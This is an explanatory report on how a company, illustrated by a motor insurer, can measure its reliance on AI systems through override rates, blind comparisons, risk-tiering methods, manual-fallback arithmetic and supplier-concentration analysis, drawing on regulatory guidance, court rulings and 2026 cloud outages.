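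The Financial Stability Board's June draft uses terms similar to IOSCO's, but not always with the same meaning. In both, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves all the AI's decisions. The board's "human-on-the-loop" is looser than IOSCO's and includes a chatbot that answers routine questions alone and calls a person only when a customer seems frustrated. Under IOSCO's definitions, any answer that nobody had a chance to stop would count as out of the loop. The board's "human-in-command" sounds like IOSCO's "human in control" but means nearly the opposite, which is high-level supervision of very autonomous AI, such as deciding how much freedom an agent gets. A company that reports to several regulators should describe what the person can do rather than rely on the label.

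IOSCO's levels are based on who has the power to stop the AI, not on whether anyone would use that power. The recruiter who interviews only the software's top five candidates is fully in control by IOSCO's definition. Finding out how much people rely on the AI takes measurement.

### Measuring reliance when a person decides

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers change. Handlers at the insurer review 3,000 claims a month and change the recommendation in 30 of them, an override rate of 1%. Dividing by all 10,000 claims instead would give 0.3%, so anyone reporting an override rate should state the denominator.

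The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms track overrides and investigate when reviewers nearly always approve, or override so often that something must be wrong with the system. A 1% override rate is a good reason to look further. Handlers may be checking carefully and finding that the system is nearly always right, or they may be accepting whatever appears on the screen.

A blind comparison can help tell these apart. The insurer draws a random sample of, say, 200 of the 3,000 claims, has handlers assess them from scratch without seeing the AI's recommendations, and compares the handlers' figures with the AI's. Two estimates rarely match exactly, so the insurer has to decide beforehand what counts as agreement, perhaps a difference of less than 5%, and use the same margin when it counts overrides.

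Suppose the handlers agree with the hidden recommendation in 176 of the 200 claims, or 88%. If they had never seen a recommendation, they would have matched it in about 88% of the 3,000 claims. In practice they match it in 99%:

99% × 3,000 = 2,970

88% × 3,000 = 2,640

2,970 − 2,640 = 330

Seeing the recommendation therefore changes about 330 reviewed decisions a month. The outcome matches the AI's in 9,970 of the 10,000 claims. In 7,000 of these matching claims no person made a judgement, in 2,640 the handler would have reached the same result anyway, and in 330 the handler would have decided differently without seeing the recommendation.

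The 330 is an estimate. With a sample of 200, the true rate of blind agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 83.5% to 92.5%, which would mean roughly 195 to 465 moved decisions. At 30 minutes a claim, the sample takes 100 hours of handlers' time, so the insurer might repeat it once or twice a year. Handlers will also notice the missing figure and may take more care than usual, in which case the test measures what they are capable of rather than how they usually work. The sample comes only from reviewed claims, so the 7,000 small ones need a separate sample.

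These numbers don't show whether the AI is right. Handlers who accept 99% of an excellent system's recommendations are doing their job well, and in many of the 330 claims the AI may have saved a handler from a mistake. But if the handlers and the system both rely on the garages' estimates, and the garages overcharge, they will agree on the same inflated figure. To find out which figures are right, the insurer needs outside evidence, such as an engineer's inspection of some of the cars.

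The insurer can also have two handlers assess the same claims without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they agree only 88% of the time, the AI disagrees with handlers no more often than they disagree with each other. If they agree 97% of the time, the insurer should find out what the AI is doing differently.

A company that can't hide the recommendation could ask reviewers to record their own figure before seeing the AI's, then let them revise it. The revisions show which decisions the AI changed. However, people who have just recorded a figure may defend it, so the method may understate the AI's influence in normal work.

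### What experiments have found

Studies measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures how often participants agree with the AI. That rate has the same weakness as the insurer's 99%, because it includes people who would have made the same decision alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts the cases where someone's first judgement was correct but wrong advice from the system led them to change it.

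Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be based on all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that people followed was probably higher.

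People rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew disregarded it. A company that rewards reviewers simply for overriding the AI more often could therefore make its decisions worse.

Kahn and colleagues believe that military training, which includes work with AI, may explain the cadets' better results, though they don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The insurer's recruits, who learned to review assessments but not to make their own, may be closer to the public than to the cadets in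 this respect.

The source of the advice mattered little. Members of the public changed their answer in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, while the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. Much of the apparent deference to machines in this experiment may be ordinary deference to advice. The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but this information made almost no difference to the public.

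People may also accept AI suggestions because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they already thought well of AI. If a handler can accept the insurer's estimate with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the 1% override rate partly reflects the effort of filling in the form. Making both options equally quick would be an easy improvement, though asking for a reason afterwards is still worthwhile.

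Other research suggests that automation bias may be less of a problem among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and did not know the subject. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work, and three others that also tested experts on suitable tasks found only weak evidence of it. Claims handlers are experts at their own job, so a company shouldn't assume they behave like online workers. But experts in a study know they are being watched, and a handler who has already seen dozens of similar claims that week may be less attentive.

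A more accurate system can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. It is also unclear how much extra time helps, since *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. A company therefore can't apply a laboratory percentage to its own staff. The research is more useful for choosing what to test, such as whether new recruits follow the AI more than experienced handlers do.

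### When a score counts as the decision

European law has its own test of reliance in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years a company could hope to avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data SCHUFA held on her. It told her her score and roughly how the scoring worked, but treated the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

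The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. It also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain how it reached the score and the bank generally doesn't know. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read the ruling as extending the rule to preparatory steps on which others rely heavily.

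Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

An insurer in the EU would have to apply Article 22 to its 7,000 small claims, because the AI settles them and payment has legal effects. Whether the article also covers the 3,000 reviewed claims is less certain. The SCHUFA ruling sets no percentage at which a company draws "strongly" on a score, and part of its reasoning concerned a three-party chain of scoring company, bank and customer. A critic could compare the 99% acceptance rate with the bank's refusals "in almost all cases", while the insurer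 could answer that handlers working alone reach the same result 88% of the time. If the insurer bought its estimates from an outside firm that assessed each claim, the case would be much more like SCHUFA's, and that firm might have to explain its calculations to customers.

Britain has since rewritten its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. California's privacy rule sets a similar test of human involvement. A company can record some evidence for both tests in its decision map: how often reviewers open the file, what they see besides the score, and the result of the last blind comparison.

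### Queues, summaries and chains of agents

The method works best when an AI system recommends something and a person accepts or rejects it, but some systems strongly influence decisions without recommending anything.

Suppose the insurer adds a system that only ranks the 3,000 reviewed claims by urgency. Handlers still decide each claim on its merits, so they have no AI decision to override. If they empty the queue every day, the order changes a customer's wait by a few hours at most. But if 150 claims arrive each day and handlers finish 140, always taking the most urgent first, they never reach the lowest-ranked claims. After a month of 20 working days, about 200 customers would still be waiting, an outcome decided by the AI's ranking.

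The map should list "which claims wait" as a separate decision point and record what happens to the claims at the bottom of the queue. To measure the system's influence on that decision, the insurer can have a handler review a few random claims from the bottom each day and judge whether they should have come sooner. Research on automation bias uses the term "error of omission" for cases where people fail to act because the system never alerted them.

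The influence of an AI summary is harder to spot when mapping decisions. Suppose claims handlers use an AI assistant to condense 40-page injury reports, and then decide whether to refuse the claim. The handler is in control by IOSCO's definition, and the insurer's map lists the AI input to refusals as "none". But if the summary leaves out a surgeon's recommendation for a second operation, even a careful handler who relies on it may refuse or underpay the claim without seeing any sign of a mistake. The map should instead list the AI input as "summary of the medical evidence" and note how often handlers open the original report.

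A blind comparison still works here if the summary is hidden from some handlers. One handler should decide from the summary and two from the full report, because handlers sometimes disagree even when they read the same material. Suppose that, in 50 claims, the two who read the full report disagree on 9, while the one who read the summary disagrees with one of them on 14. The summary then accounts for about 5 of those disagreements, or one claim in ten. The insurer would want a larger sample before acting on so small a difference, but it could immediately read the full reports on the disputed claims to see what the summaries left out.

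When AI agents work in a chain, there may be no step that anyone would call the decision. One agent reads a customer's email and classifies it as a complaint, another finds the claim and proposes a sum, and a third pays it and writes the letter. Reviewing each agent separately can be misleading, because errors add up along the chain even if each agent looks reliable. If a case passes through five steps and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one case in ten will contain an error (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

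For a chain of AI agents, it makes sense to work backwards from the effects. The route the agents take may vary from case to case and change when they gain new tools, so a map of it would soon be out of date. Agents can usually affect the outside world in only a few ways: pay money, send a letter, change a record, delete a file. The company treats each effect that it can't easily undo as a decision point, lists every earlier step as an AI input, and makes one person accountable for the result. Human approval belongs just before that effect.

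The person who approves the final step sees only what the earlier agents passed on, so they face the same problem as someone relying on a summary. The Financial Stability Board suggests recording an agent's intermediate steps, including its reasoning for each choice, the data and tools it used, and how it defined success. An approver can't read all of this for every payment, but a reviewer can read the full record for a small random sample and check whether the approved result follows from what the customer originally wrote.

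Working backwards from a decision can also reveal systems that seemed unrelated to it. If the insurer's filing agent puts a medical letter in the wrong customer's folder, the claims system estimates the injury without it, and the handler reviews a file that looks complete. The filing agent therefore belongs on the map as an input to the payment, even though it does not assess claims.

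## Judging how serious each dependence is

The motor insurer's decision map shows several uses of AI, from the fraud alert to the filing of medical letters. The insurer can't prepare equally for all of them to fail, so it has to rank them. It can do most of the ranking using the inventory, the map and a few conversations, without switching off any of the AI systems.

### Five questions

The assessment starts with how critical the operation is. Paying claims is critical for the insurer, unlike tidying emails. The next step is to judge how much of the operation depends on the AI. The map is more useful than the inventory for this, because it shows that the claims system settles 7,000 claims a month on its own and influences many of the rest.

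The assessor then asks how quickly a failure would cause harm. The answer should be in hours or days rather than a rating such as "high", which means something different in every department. The next question is whether the company can reverse an error. That depends partly on who would notice it, since an insurer can correct an underpayment only if somebody finds it.

The last question is what could replace the AI. Having staff do the work by hand is an adequate answer only if someone has counted the staff available to do it.

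| Question | Claims system | Filing agent | Writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How critical is the operation? | Critical | Not critical | Not critical |
| How much of it rests on the AI? | Nearly every payment | Little: it names and files scans, and staff do the rest of the record-keeping | The wording of emails |
| How fast does harm follow? | Within days | Weeks if the agent stops, minutes if it deletes a folder | Hardly any harm |
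| Can the insurer reverse errors? | Underpayments if someone notices, write-offs rarely | Not if it deletes the only copy | Usually, before the email goes out |
| What could replace it? | Eight handlers | A clerk for a few hours a day | Staff write their own emails |

If the filing agent stops, little happens, but if it goes wrong, the damage could be permanent. A reassuring answer to the first two questions is therefore not enough. The assessor has to ask about speed and reversibility both for an AI that stops and for one that keeps working badly.

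The claims manager knows the answers best but has a reason to understate the dependence, since a high rating brings more paperwork. Somebody else should question the manager's answers. American bank supervisors call this "effective challenge" and want the challenger to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force a change.

### Exposure and purpose

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains one of the two published methods most useful here. It assesses a model's materiality by its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can often measure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the model is for, and assessing it takes judgement. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage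 its financial risks generally rank higher.

A model can be of higher materiality "either through model exposure or purpose", so a high rating on either is enough. For example, a model that checks a few dozen payments a year against sanctions lists affects little money, but it serves a legal duty, which alone justifies close oversight.

The insurer can borrow this test even though it isn't an American bank. If its average payment is £1,500, the claims system influences £15 million a month, so its exposure is high. It also scores high on purpose, because the insurer owes its customers those payments by law. The writing assistant scores low on both. SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, but its advice on immaterial models would suit the assistant. That advice is to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions in which its use could become material. The assistant's use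 could become material if, for example, the personnel department started ranking applicants with it.

The test has two weaknesses outside banking. First, it takes effort. CRA, a consultancy that sells help with the task, expects many banks to discover this when they try to quantify exposure. Second, SR 26-2 defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, while the 2011 guidance also included damage to reputation. CRA argues that banks still need to weigh both. The insurer certainly does, because a system that underpays customers would improve the company's financial results until somebody sued.

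### The Jersey ladder

The *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), from the island's financial regulator, the Jersey Financial Services Commission, offers a method that a small company could apply in an afternoon. It defines three levels of impact (low, medium and higher) and describes each using eight factors. Applied to the insurer's two tools, the method gives these results.

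| Factor | Claims system | Writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customer impact | Higher: direct and hard to put right | Low: indirect at most |
| Regulatory reporting | Low: none | Low: none |
| Financial crime | Low: a separate model looks for fraud | Low: none |
| Data sensitivity | Higher: personal data on a large scale | Low, unless staff paste in confidential files |
| Autonomy | Medium on paper, higher in practice | Low: staff decide what to send |
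| Complexity | Medium | Higher: a large and opaque model |
| Reversibility | Medium for payments, higher for write-offs | Low: easy to correct |
| Reliance on a supplier | Higher: payments stop without it | Low: not critical |

A dependence rated low gets a register entry, an owner, basic checks on the supplier and data, user guidance, a test before use and a periodic review. A higher rating adds senior approval, independent validation, stronger monitoring, stricter control of changes, and an explicit fallback or manual override.

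The claims system belongs on the top level, but the insurer could easily rate it medium, the level for AI that informs decisions without settling them and whose decisions a person meaningfully reviews. The official procedure would support a medium rating, so whoever fills in the ladder should use the oversight observed in the decision map, which shows no real review of small claims.

The writing assistant belongs at the bottom despite its complexity. The Jersey Financial Services Commission accepts that some of the ladder's factors won't apply to some uses, and says the ladder is neither a checklist nor a new taxonomy. Low-impact productivity tools need only light controls unless they affect regulated activity, customer outcomes, confidential data or regulatory submissions. If one handler pastes an injury report into the assistant, that handler's use no longer qualifies for light controls,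 even if the other uses are harmless.

Singapore's central bank makes a similar distinction in its guidelines on AI risk, finalised on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough when AI drafts emails or summarises internal meetings, while insurance underwriting needs stricter controls. Firms have until October 2027 to set up an inventory and be able to assess risks, and another year to put testing, monitoring and human control in place.

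Complexity is the most disputed factor. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, objected to Singapore's draft using it as a main driver, arguing that risk depends on how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and the possible consequences. The insurer's two tools support this objection, since the more complex one matters less. Complexity still affects how hard it is to notice that a system has gone wrong, so it is a reason to check a material system more often.

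### How an average hides the answer that matters

Companies with hundreds of entries often score the answer to each question from 1 to 5, take a weighted average and put everything above some threshold in the top tier. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) finds that organisations' AI risk practices rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. Averaging makes such scores look more precise than they are, and it has another flaw that better scoring would not fix.

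Suppose the insurer weights the five questions equally and sets the threshold at 3.5. It compares the filing agent with a tool that forecasts the response to advertising.

| Question | Filing agent | Advertising forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 1 | 3 |
| Share resting on the AI | 2 | 3 |
| Speed of harm | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing errors | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of replacing the AI | 1 | 2 |
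| Average | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The agent that could permanently destroy customers' medical letters ranks below a forecast whose worst result is a wasted advertisement. Doubling the weight on reversibility raises the agent's score to 2.7 and puts it first, but leaves it well short of the top tier. It would reach that tier only if reversibility had more than five times the weight of any other question. An average lets good answers offset bad ones, so the agent scores lower because it is easy to replace, even though replacing it wouldn't recover a deleted file.

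Under a single-answer rule, one sufficiently bad answer sets the tier regardless of the others. The insurer could put a use case in the top tier if losing it would breach a tolerance before a replacement was running, or if an error could do serious harm that nobody could undo or that nobody would notice in time. The claims system and the filing agent belong in the top tier, but the advertising forecast does not.

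These rules can also put too many tools in the top tier. If any one of Jersey's eight factors were enough, the writing assistant would get there on complexity alone, and so would almost everything built on a large language model. A top tier that holds half the inventory is useless for setting priorities. The company therefore has to choose carefully which few answers can put a tool in the top tier on their own, and write down why it chose them. Scores can still help to sort the use cases within a tier, although a number with a unit is better, such as how many days the company could manage without the AI.

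### How long the insurer could manage by hand

The insurer can work out that number for the claims system. Its earlier estimate of 32 handlers assumed 30 minutes for every claim and an eight-hour day with no breaks. Timing the handlers shows that larger claims do take about 30 minutes by hand, but small ones take about 16. Since small claims make up 70% of the total, the average is about 20 minutes. Meetings, breaks and phone calls leave 6.5 productive hours a day.

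6.5 hours × 3 claims an hour = 19.5 claims per handler per day

500 ÷ 19.5 = 25.6, so the work needs 26 handlers

8 × 19.5 = 156 claims cleared per day

500 − 156 = 344 claims added to the backlog per day

Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance. If the limit were two working days for each claim, the insurer would miss it on the third day of an outage, because the handlers would have cleared 468 claims by that evening and some of the first day's 500 would still be waiting. The directors might decide that this is stricter than customers need, since most people can drive a car with a dented door, and set a limit of 2,000 waiting claims instead. The backlog would reach 1,720 after five working days and 2,064 after six, so the insurer would exceed that limit on the sixth day.

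A company should base its tolerance on the harm to customers, not on what it can manage. If the insurer had done the sum first and then chosen a limit that eight handlers could meet, the tolerance would only reflect its staffing. A count of claims also doesn't show who is waiting, so the handlers should start with customers whose cars can't be driven.

Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter.

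| Situation | Cleared by hand per day | Added to backlog per day | Day the backlog passes 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight handlers, 500 claims a day | 156 | 344 | 6th |
| Only five of the eight can assess a claim unaided | 97.5 | 402.5 | 5th |
| Eight handlers in an icy week, 800 claims a day | 156 | 644 | 4th |
| A fixed price list settles the small claims, and eight handlers do the rest | 104 | 46 | 44th |

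The scenario in the second row is a real possibility, because the recruits learned only to review the system's figures. The last row shows that a crude fallback can help far more than a few extra people. Paying claims from the price list would overpay some customers and underpay others, but it would leave the handlers with only the 150 larger claims a day, at 30 minutes each. Four more handlers would then be enough to stop the backlog from growing.

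If the system came back after a six-day outage, it could estimate all 2,064 waiting claims almost immediately, but handlers would have to review about 620 of them on top of their usual 150 a day. They would be under pressure to approve these claims quickly, before anyone had confirmed that the system was working properly again.

All of this is still arithmetic. Only a live exercise will show whether handlers really manage 19.5 claims a day in the second week.

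### Errors that stop nothing

An outage gets attention, but if the claims system keeps running and produces wrong figures, the queue still clears, no tolerance is breached and nobody opens the outage plan. The insurer has to assess this kind of failure separately, mainly by how long it would take to notice.

Suppose a model update makes the system underestimate the cost of every electric car repair by £300, and electric cars account for 4% of claims, or 20 a day.

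affected customers = wrong decisions per day × working days until someone stops them

If somebody notices the error after one day, the insurer has underpaid 20 customers. A monthly review would find 400, a quarterly review 1,200, and an annual test 4,800, and the insurer would owe those 4,800 customers £1.44 million. The system is equally faulty in each case, and only the delay in noticing differs.

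The usual management figures would probably not reveal the error, because the average payment across all claims would fall by only £12. Random checks are more likely to reveal it. If a handler reassesses ten claims a day without seeing the system's figure, which takes about half of one person's productive time, an electric car will come up every two or three days. If it takes five low estimates for anyone to suspect a pattern, about 250 customers will already be affected. If the handler always includes two electric cars in the ten, the fifth low estimate comes on the third day, after about 60 customers are affected. This only works if someone thinks of electric cars in advance, so the insurer should draw extra checks from whatever is new or unusual, including recently added types of claim.

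A company can set a tolerance for wrong decisions as well as for delays. If the insurer accepts no more than 200 wrong payments from a single fault, it has ten working days to find a fault that affects only electric cars. A fault in every small claim would affect 350 customers on the first day, so a weekly report would come too late. The insurer would need an automatic alarm, such as one that holds payments when the estimates shift sharply overnight.

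Two of the Jersey Financial Services Commission's example scenarios describe silent failures. In one, a fraud model that worked well at first weakens as fraudsters change their methods, and the firm finds out only after a serious fraud. The commission suggests tracking both false alarms and missed cases, with thresholds that trigger a review. Missed cases are harder to track. The motor insurer's handlers look only at claims with an alert, so the insurer would learn about missed fraud only by investigating a random sample of claims without one.

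In the other scenario, an outside AI service that helps a firm check new customers' documents becomes unavailable, and the firm keeps accepting customers without the warnings the service would have raised. The insurer's fraud check could fail in the same way, because a claim without an alert looks the same whether the model cleared it or never checked it. There is a simple fix. The file for a claim without an alert should show either "checked, no alert" or "not checked", and payment should wait if the claim was not checked.

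### Before and after safeguards

Each use case needs two risk ratings, one for the risk before any safeguards and one for the risk that remains after them. The Financial Stability Board calls these inherent risk and residual risk. SR 26-2 uses "inherent risk" more narrowly, for features of the model itself such as its assumptions, complexity and input quality, so a company that uses both sources should decide which meaning it will follow.

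The claims system's inherent risk is high. Its residual risk is modest on paper because a handler approves each payment, but handlers barely review small claims, so the residual risk there is about the same as the inherent risk. Their review does reduce the risk for larger claims, and the blind comparison helps to estimate by how much.

It is safer to set the tier by inherent risk and use residual risk to decide whether to accept the use at all. Otherwise, if handler review moved the claims system to a lower tier, the insurer would check both the system and the review less often, and nobody would notice when the review stopped working. This approach does give some well-controlled systems more attention than they need.

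### When to assess again

Ratings go out of date as people extend a use or models degrade. The Financial Stability Board's June draft named decisions to scale up, incidents and drops in performance as reasons to reassess a use. The October version still calls for assessment at inception "and thereafter", PYMNTS reports. A rating can also fall, for example when a technology matures and the firm learns to control it.

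Extending a system to a new use deserves particular care. According to the Federal Reserve, even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a bank that uses a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and review its controls. The motor insurer's system may have been excellent on windscreens, but that would be little evidence of how well it handles a bent chassis.

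Each assumption in the fallback calculation can change, which gives the insurer some triggers for reassessment that a general policy would miss. If the insurer relies on the price list and one of its eight handlers leaves, the backlog reaches 2,000 on the 34th day instead of the 44th. Growth in claims has a similar effect. The insurer should reassess when fewer people can assess a claim unaided, when daily claims rise by, say, a tenth, and when the supplier changes the model. The person responsible for the rating would then learn of an unfilled vacancy, which never happened while the insurer was gradually becoming dependent.

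### Many small uses

A company can miss some dependence if it rates each use of a system separately. The six departments that share the writing assistant would each be right to rate their own use as trivial. But if the assistant saves 120 people half an hour a day, the insurer would lose 60 hours of work a day without it, the productive time of more than nine people. The company should also rate each system once for all its uses. Adding up uses by supplier shows whether the company relies heavily on a few suppliers.

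Systems that share data can also go wrong together. SR 26-2 counts reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as part of a bank's aggregate risk, along with interactions between models. If the insurer's claims system and fraud model learned from the same records of past repairs and the price of parts then jumps, the claims system will underestimate repair costs and the fraud model will flag honest garage bills as inflated. A handler who sees a low estimate beside a fraud alert may take each as confirmation of the other, although both come from the same outdated prices.

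Fallbacks can also rely on the same people. The plan for a claims outage uses all 52 productive hours that the eight handlers have between them each day. The plan for losing the fraud model might have the same people checking claims by eye, and the plan for losing the medical summaries would have them reading 40-page reports. Each plan is credible by itself, but a fault at a shared cloud service could trigger all three on the same morning. The insurer should list the people and hours each fallback needs, then add up the hours for the plans that could start together.

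## Tracing dependence on AI suppliers

To know which fallback plans it might have to start on the same morning, the insurer has to know which of its systems share suppliers. Its contracts name the companies that sold it the software, but a purchased AI product usually depends on several other companies.

### The chain behind a purchased product

Suppose the insurer bought its claims system from a small software vendor. A foundation model from another company reads the photographs and the garage's estimate. The vendor's own software then compares the damage with repair records from a data firm. The vendor runs this software on computers rented from a cloud provider. If the model runs in a second cloud, a fault at either provider can stop the claims system.

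| Link | What it does for the claims system | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sells, updates and supports the product | Faults go unrepaired, and eventually the service ends |
| Foundation model | Reads photographs and garage estimates | No new estimates |
| Cloud | Runs the software | Everything stops at once |
| Data firm | Supplies records of past repairs | Estimates continue but go out of date |

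The data firm is the easiest link to forget because losing it stops nothing, although the insurer would underpay more customers as prices rose.

How much a company can find out about its AI suppliers depends partly on how it obtained the AI. A case study in the Financial Stability Board's June draft describes banks that distinguish between models they adapt, models they use unchanged, and AI embedded in a wider product. A bank that adapts a model has to know which model it is, but a company whose accounting software gains an AI feature may never have heard of the model's developer.

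### Following the chain

The contract and its annexes are the first documents to check. If the product handles personal data, the data protection annex may be the quickest way to identify the model's developer. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so the annex often lists these other processors. It won't list firms that only send data to the vendor, such as the one with the repair records.

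The insurer can then send the vendor a short questionnaire:

- Which foundation models does the product use, in which versions and for which steps?
- Who hosts the software, who hosts the model, and in which region?
- If the model is unavailable, does the product switch to another or stop?
- Do you or the developer keep our data, or train models on it?
- How much notice will you give before you change the model?
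- Which of your own suppliers would take you longest to replace?

The Financial Stability Board also suggests asking how a provider has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

The insurer can check some of the answers against technical records. If the software runs on the insurer's own machines, network logs show which outside services it contacts. If the vendor hosts the software, those calls leave from the vendor's servers, where the insurer can't see them. The insurer can still record when the product fails and compare the times with the outages that cloud providers and model developers announce.

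A single match between a supplier's outage and a company's disruption is weak evidence that the company depends on that supplier. When Google's cloud service failed in London on 20 October 2026, users reported trouble with banks, delivery firms and a broadcaster, but nobody had confirmed that all of it came from Google, according to The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026). Three matches on different dates would be hard to explain without such a dependence.

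The results belong on the inventory's second sheet, beside the name of each system's model. The sheet also needs columns for the cloud provider, any outside data, and whether the insurer learned this from the contract, from the vendor's answer, or by inference from outages.

### What vendors leave out

Banks told the Financial Stability Board that they often can't see a vendor's training data, the details of its model or what the vendor does with their data. Vendors treat much of this as commercially sensitive. Many offer an AI card instead, a short document that describes a model's data, intended uses, known errors and limits. The board points out that these cards rarely address the needs of financial firms and may not explain how to connect the model safely to a firm's own systems. Vendors may also offer a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, which an outside auditor must award. It covers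 how the vendor governs its AI, so the insurer could not use it to check whether the estimates for electric cars are right.

A vendor that won't name its model may still answer if the insurer lists the model developers it already depends on and asks whether the product uses any of them. A "yes" reveals less than a full description would, and it is enough for the insurer to count how much depends on one developer.

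Some of the missing information doesn't exist. In one of the board's examples, a large insurance company wants to use a language model for initial claims processing, and the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model reaches its outputs. The company compensates by giving the system to only some of its claims staff, having qualified people check each output before use, and sending no output directly to customers. The board calls such controls "sub-optimal" and accepts that a firm may have to reject a product if they don't reduce the risk enough. Rejecting a product is easier before buying it than after claims staff have lost the skill to assess claims themselves.

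### Measuring concentration

Suppose the insurer has twelve critical AI use cases from nine vendors, three of which supply two each. That looks well spread. A common way to check is to add up the squares of the suppliers' shares, as competition authorities do when they judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The result is 1 if one supplier provides everything and approaches 0 as the number of suppliers with equal shares grows.

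By vendor: 3 × (2/12)² + 6 × (1/12)² = 18/144 = 0.125

The insurer then traces the models. Eight of the twelve use cases run on one foundation model, and two other models carry two each.

By model: (8/12)² + 2 × (2/12)² = 72/144 = 0.50

Dividing 1 by each result gives the number of equal shares that would produce the same concentration. For the insurer, that number is eight for vendors but only two for models.

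If the vendors of two of those eight use cases refuse to name their model, the insurer can give only a range. The figure is still 0.50 if both use cases run on the dominant model. It falls to 46/144, or 0.32, if each runs on a model that nothing else uses. The higher figure is safer for planning.

The insurer should repeat the calculation for clouds, because models and clouds fail in different ways. Several clouds may offer the same model, so an outage at one need not stop all eight use cases that rely on the model, whereas a flaw in the model would affect every one. Conversely, an outage at one data centre could stop two different models that run there. If ten of the twelve use cases ran in one cloud and two in another, the figure would be 104/144, or 0.72.

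The index counts every use case equally, although the claims system matters far more than most. A board would probably find "eight of our twelve critical uses depend on one model" more useful than an index of 0.50. The index is better for comparing one year with the next, or vendors with models.

### Two outages in 2026

The October failure at Google Cloud began just after 7am and lasted about eight hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that it affected one of Google's three London zones (separate groups of data centres) and that Google blamed a "power event". Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours. The outage also disrupted the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales.

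On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email and calendar service failed worldwide. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced full recovery on Saturday, after more than 24 hours of disruption, and cites an analyst's estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers fared somewhat better.

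The November failure also disrupted AI tools whose models were working. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with the connectors that link their assistants to Microsoft 365. If the insurer had an agent that read customers' emails through such a connector, the model would still have answered questions, but no emails would have reached it. A map that listed only the model and its cloud would have missed the agent's dependence on the connector.

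### When a government restricts a supplier

Companies that work for the US government faced a different problem in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

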